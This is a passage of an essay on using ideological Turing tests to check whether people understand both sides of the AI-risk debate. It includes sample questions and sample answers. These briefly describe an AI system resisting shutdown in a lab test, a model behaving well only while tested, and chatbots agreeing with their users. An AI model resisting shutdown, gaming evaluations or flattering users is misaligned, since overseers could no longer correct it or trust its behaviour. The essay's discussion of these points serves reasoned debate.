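Chatbots have been less reliable as judges. When the Experimental History team gave 48 of their statements to GPT-4 in May 2024, it accepted fakes even more often than the human readers did. Newer models may do better. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models to score the political lean of responses. The models' scores agreed closely but did not place a deliberately balanced response at the center, so agreement among models doesn't rule out a shared bias. A reader who practices on a chatbot may pass too easily, especially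 since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

### Attempts on AI risk

The best-known attempt on AI risk comes from Doom Debates, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. In the 2024 episode *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own p(doom) at about 50% and that of his guest, the economist Robin Hanson, at under 1%. Shapira had prepared by reading nearly everything Hanson had written on the subject and by arguing Hanson's position in an elaborate ideological Turing test. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he admits that this wasn't enough to anticipate Hanson's answers.

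Hanson's views were hard to imitate because of how they were connected. An impostor who knew only that he expected slow progress could not have explained why. Hanson thought human-level AI might take a century because he tracked how many jobs machines had taken over, while Shapira tracked how many kinds of task AI could do and how well. Hanson also thought culture, through which people collect and spread innovations, had played as large a role in human progress as intelligence.

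Nobody judged Shapira's exercise blind. It also tested whether he could imitate one person, which is harder in some ways than passing as a typical skeptic. But the debate let him compare his version of the view with that person's own answers, which most contests don't allow.

LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* lists posts about the test, including the results of a 2015 contest on vegetarianism and a November 2025 attempt on effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety. It lists no contest on AI risk, and nobody appears to have published one with blind judges elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration didn't include one either, though the two sides understood each other fairly well and still disagreed.

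### Four questions for a test

An organizer first has to decide which view the impostors should imitate. Bender's admirers might reject a genuine follower of Narayanan and Kapoor as a fake, and vice versa. One solution is to recruit only skeptics who put p(doom) below 1% and expect AI to transform society slowly. The concerned group could be people who put p(doom) above 20%, mainly because of misaligned AI.

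The questions should test whether someone knows the other side's reasons, not its gossip. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, on the blog Bet On It, Caplan predicts that questions about current events or political moods would give him away, even though he can state his opponents' arguments. In a test about AI risk, asking which safety researcher just left which company would mostly show who reads X.

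It also helps to ask about each step in the case separately. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) divides his case into three claims: that superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. A skeptic may reject only one. The four questions below are meant to separate the two groups, though no one has tried them.

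| Question | Likely concerned answer | Likely skeptical answer |
|---|---|---|
| In a laboratory test, an AI system tried to avoid being shut down. What can we learn from that about future systems? | Unintended goals can produce this behavior, and more capable systems will hide it better | Little, because the test was contrived; behavior in ordinary use matters more |
| If AI could do all the work of an AI researcher, what would limit how fast the world changed? | Not much, because AI would improve itself and find ways around most obstacles | Experiments, factories, regulators and customers would all still take time |
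| Could people correct a dangerous AI after it first did serious harm? | Perhaps not, because the first serious failure could be the last | Probably, because smaller failures would come first and people would respond |
| What could happen in the next two years that would change your estimate most? | A reliable way to check what a model is aiming at would lower it | AI evading shutdown and acquiring resources outside a laboratory would raise it |

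A concerned person posing as a skeptic might answer the question about shutdown like this: "It's just autocomplete, so it can't want anything. The companies invent these stories to raise money, and people believe them because they've seen too many films." Some skeptics do talk like this, but the answer is weak because it doesn't address the shutdown test.

A stronger impostor might write: "The result doesn't mean much on its own. The researchers took away nearly every acceptable option, and the model did what a character in that kind of story would do. I'd want to know whether it happens in normal use and whether it still happens when you reword the setup. If so, I wouldn't give the model my email password. But there are a lot of steps between that and extinction, and people can intervene at any of them."

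In the other direction, a weak impostor might write that the AI has woken up, wants to live and will soon decide that humans are a threat. A strong one might write: "It doesn't have to fear death. It had a task it couldn't finish if someone switched it off. This one was clumsy, and we could read its reasoning. I'm worried about the one that knows it's being tested and behaves until the test is over."

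Both strong answers concede something, as people who know a view well often do. The skeptic admits that the system might be unsafe with a password, and the concerned writer admits that the current system was clumsy.

### What passing and failing show

Passing the test shows that someone has learned what a view says and how its holders express it. Caplan claimed more, calling the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also argued that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it accurately and still disagree. But if people concerned about AI risk and people skeptical of it could both pass, that argument would count against both positions.

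The economist Noah Smith objected in *Against Ideological Turing Test* (Noahpinion, 2014) that people can pass the test by memorizing a script. To demonstrate, he gave a fluent answer about a basic principle of the Austrian school of economics, then admitted that he had copied it from a website and had no idea what it meant. Some readers replied that students can memorize exam answers too, and one pointed out that a good examiner sets questions that students can't answer by memorizing.

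That defense is weaker now that a chatbot can write a new answer to almost any question. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that language models could keep up a convincing debate but could not show that they understood the deeper structure of the dialogue. People who recite a chatbot's answers may understand even less. An organizer could have entrants write under supervision or answer follow-up questions live.

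Someone can also understand a view well without having met every argument for it. Four short answers have room for perhaps ten arguments, so a person who knows the ten most common ones could pass. Passing also doesn't show that they weighed those arguments fairly. They might describe the case for danger accurately but give it no weight because they dislike the people who make it. Even someone who has weighed everything fairly may have no reason to change their mind, because they may have understood the arguments and correctly found them weak.

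Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, raises a different objection, that the test measures how well someone models other people's beliefs, when the aim is usually to find out what is true. Davis prefers *steelmanning*, or improving an opponent's argument before answering it. Davis was replying to Rob Bensinger's post *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad*. Bensinger worries that people who steelman too readily will fail to understand views very different from their own. A reader concerned about AI risk could build an excellent case for skepticism that no skeptic believes, and would need a skeptic to point this out.

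Davis admits he couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and accepts this because time is limited. But he would be alarmed if he did no better after debating a believer. Defenders of the test can use this example to argue that failing can be much more informative than passing. Suppose 90% of people who understand a view pass, and so do 60% of people who don't, because of memorized scripts and lenient judges. If someone had a 50% chance of understanding the view before the test, passing raises that chance only to 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%.

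But people can fail the test for reasons unrelated to understanding. Somin partly blamed his poor result on not using much aggressive rhetoric. Judges should therefore mark the sentence that gave an impostor away. If a skeptic posing as someone worried about AI risk wrote that AI must be conscious to be dangerous, they have misunderstood the argument and should go back to reading. A skeptic who was caught only for sounding too cheerful may have understood it well.

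A reader who can't find 350 judges can show one answer to one opponent and ask what is wrong with it. A specific correction can reveal an argument the reader has missed, whereas a single verdict of "genuine" or "fake" is of little use.
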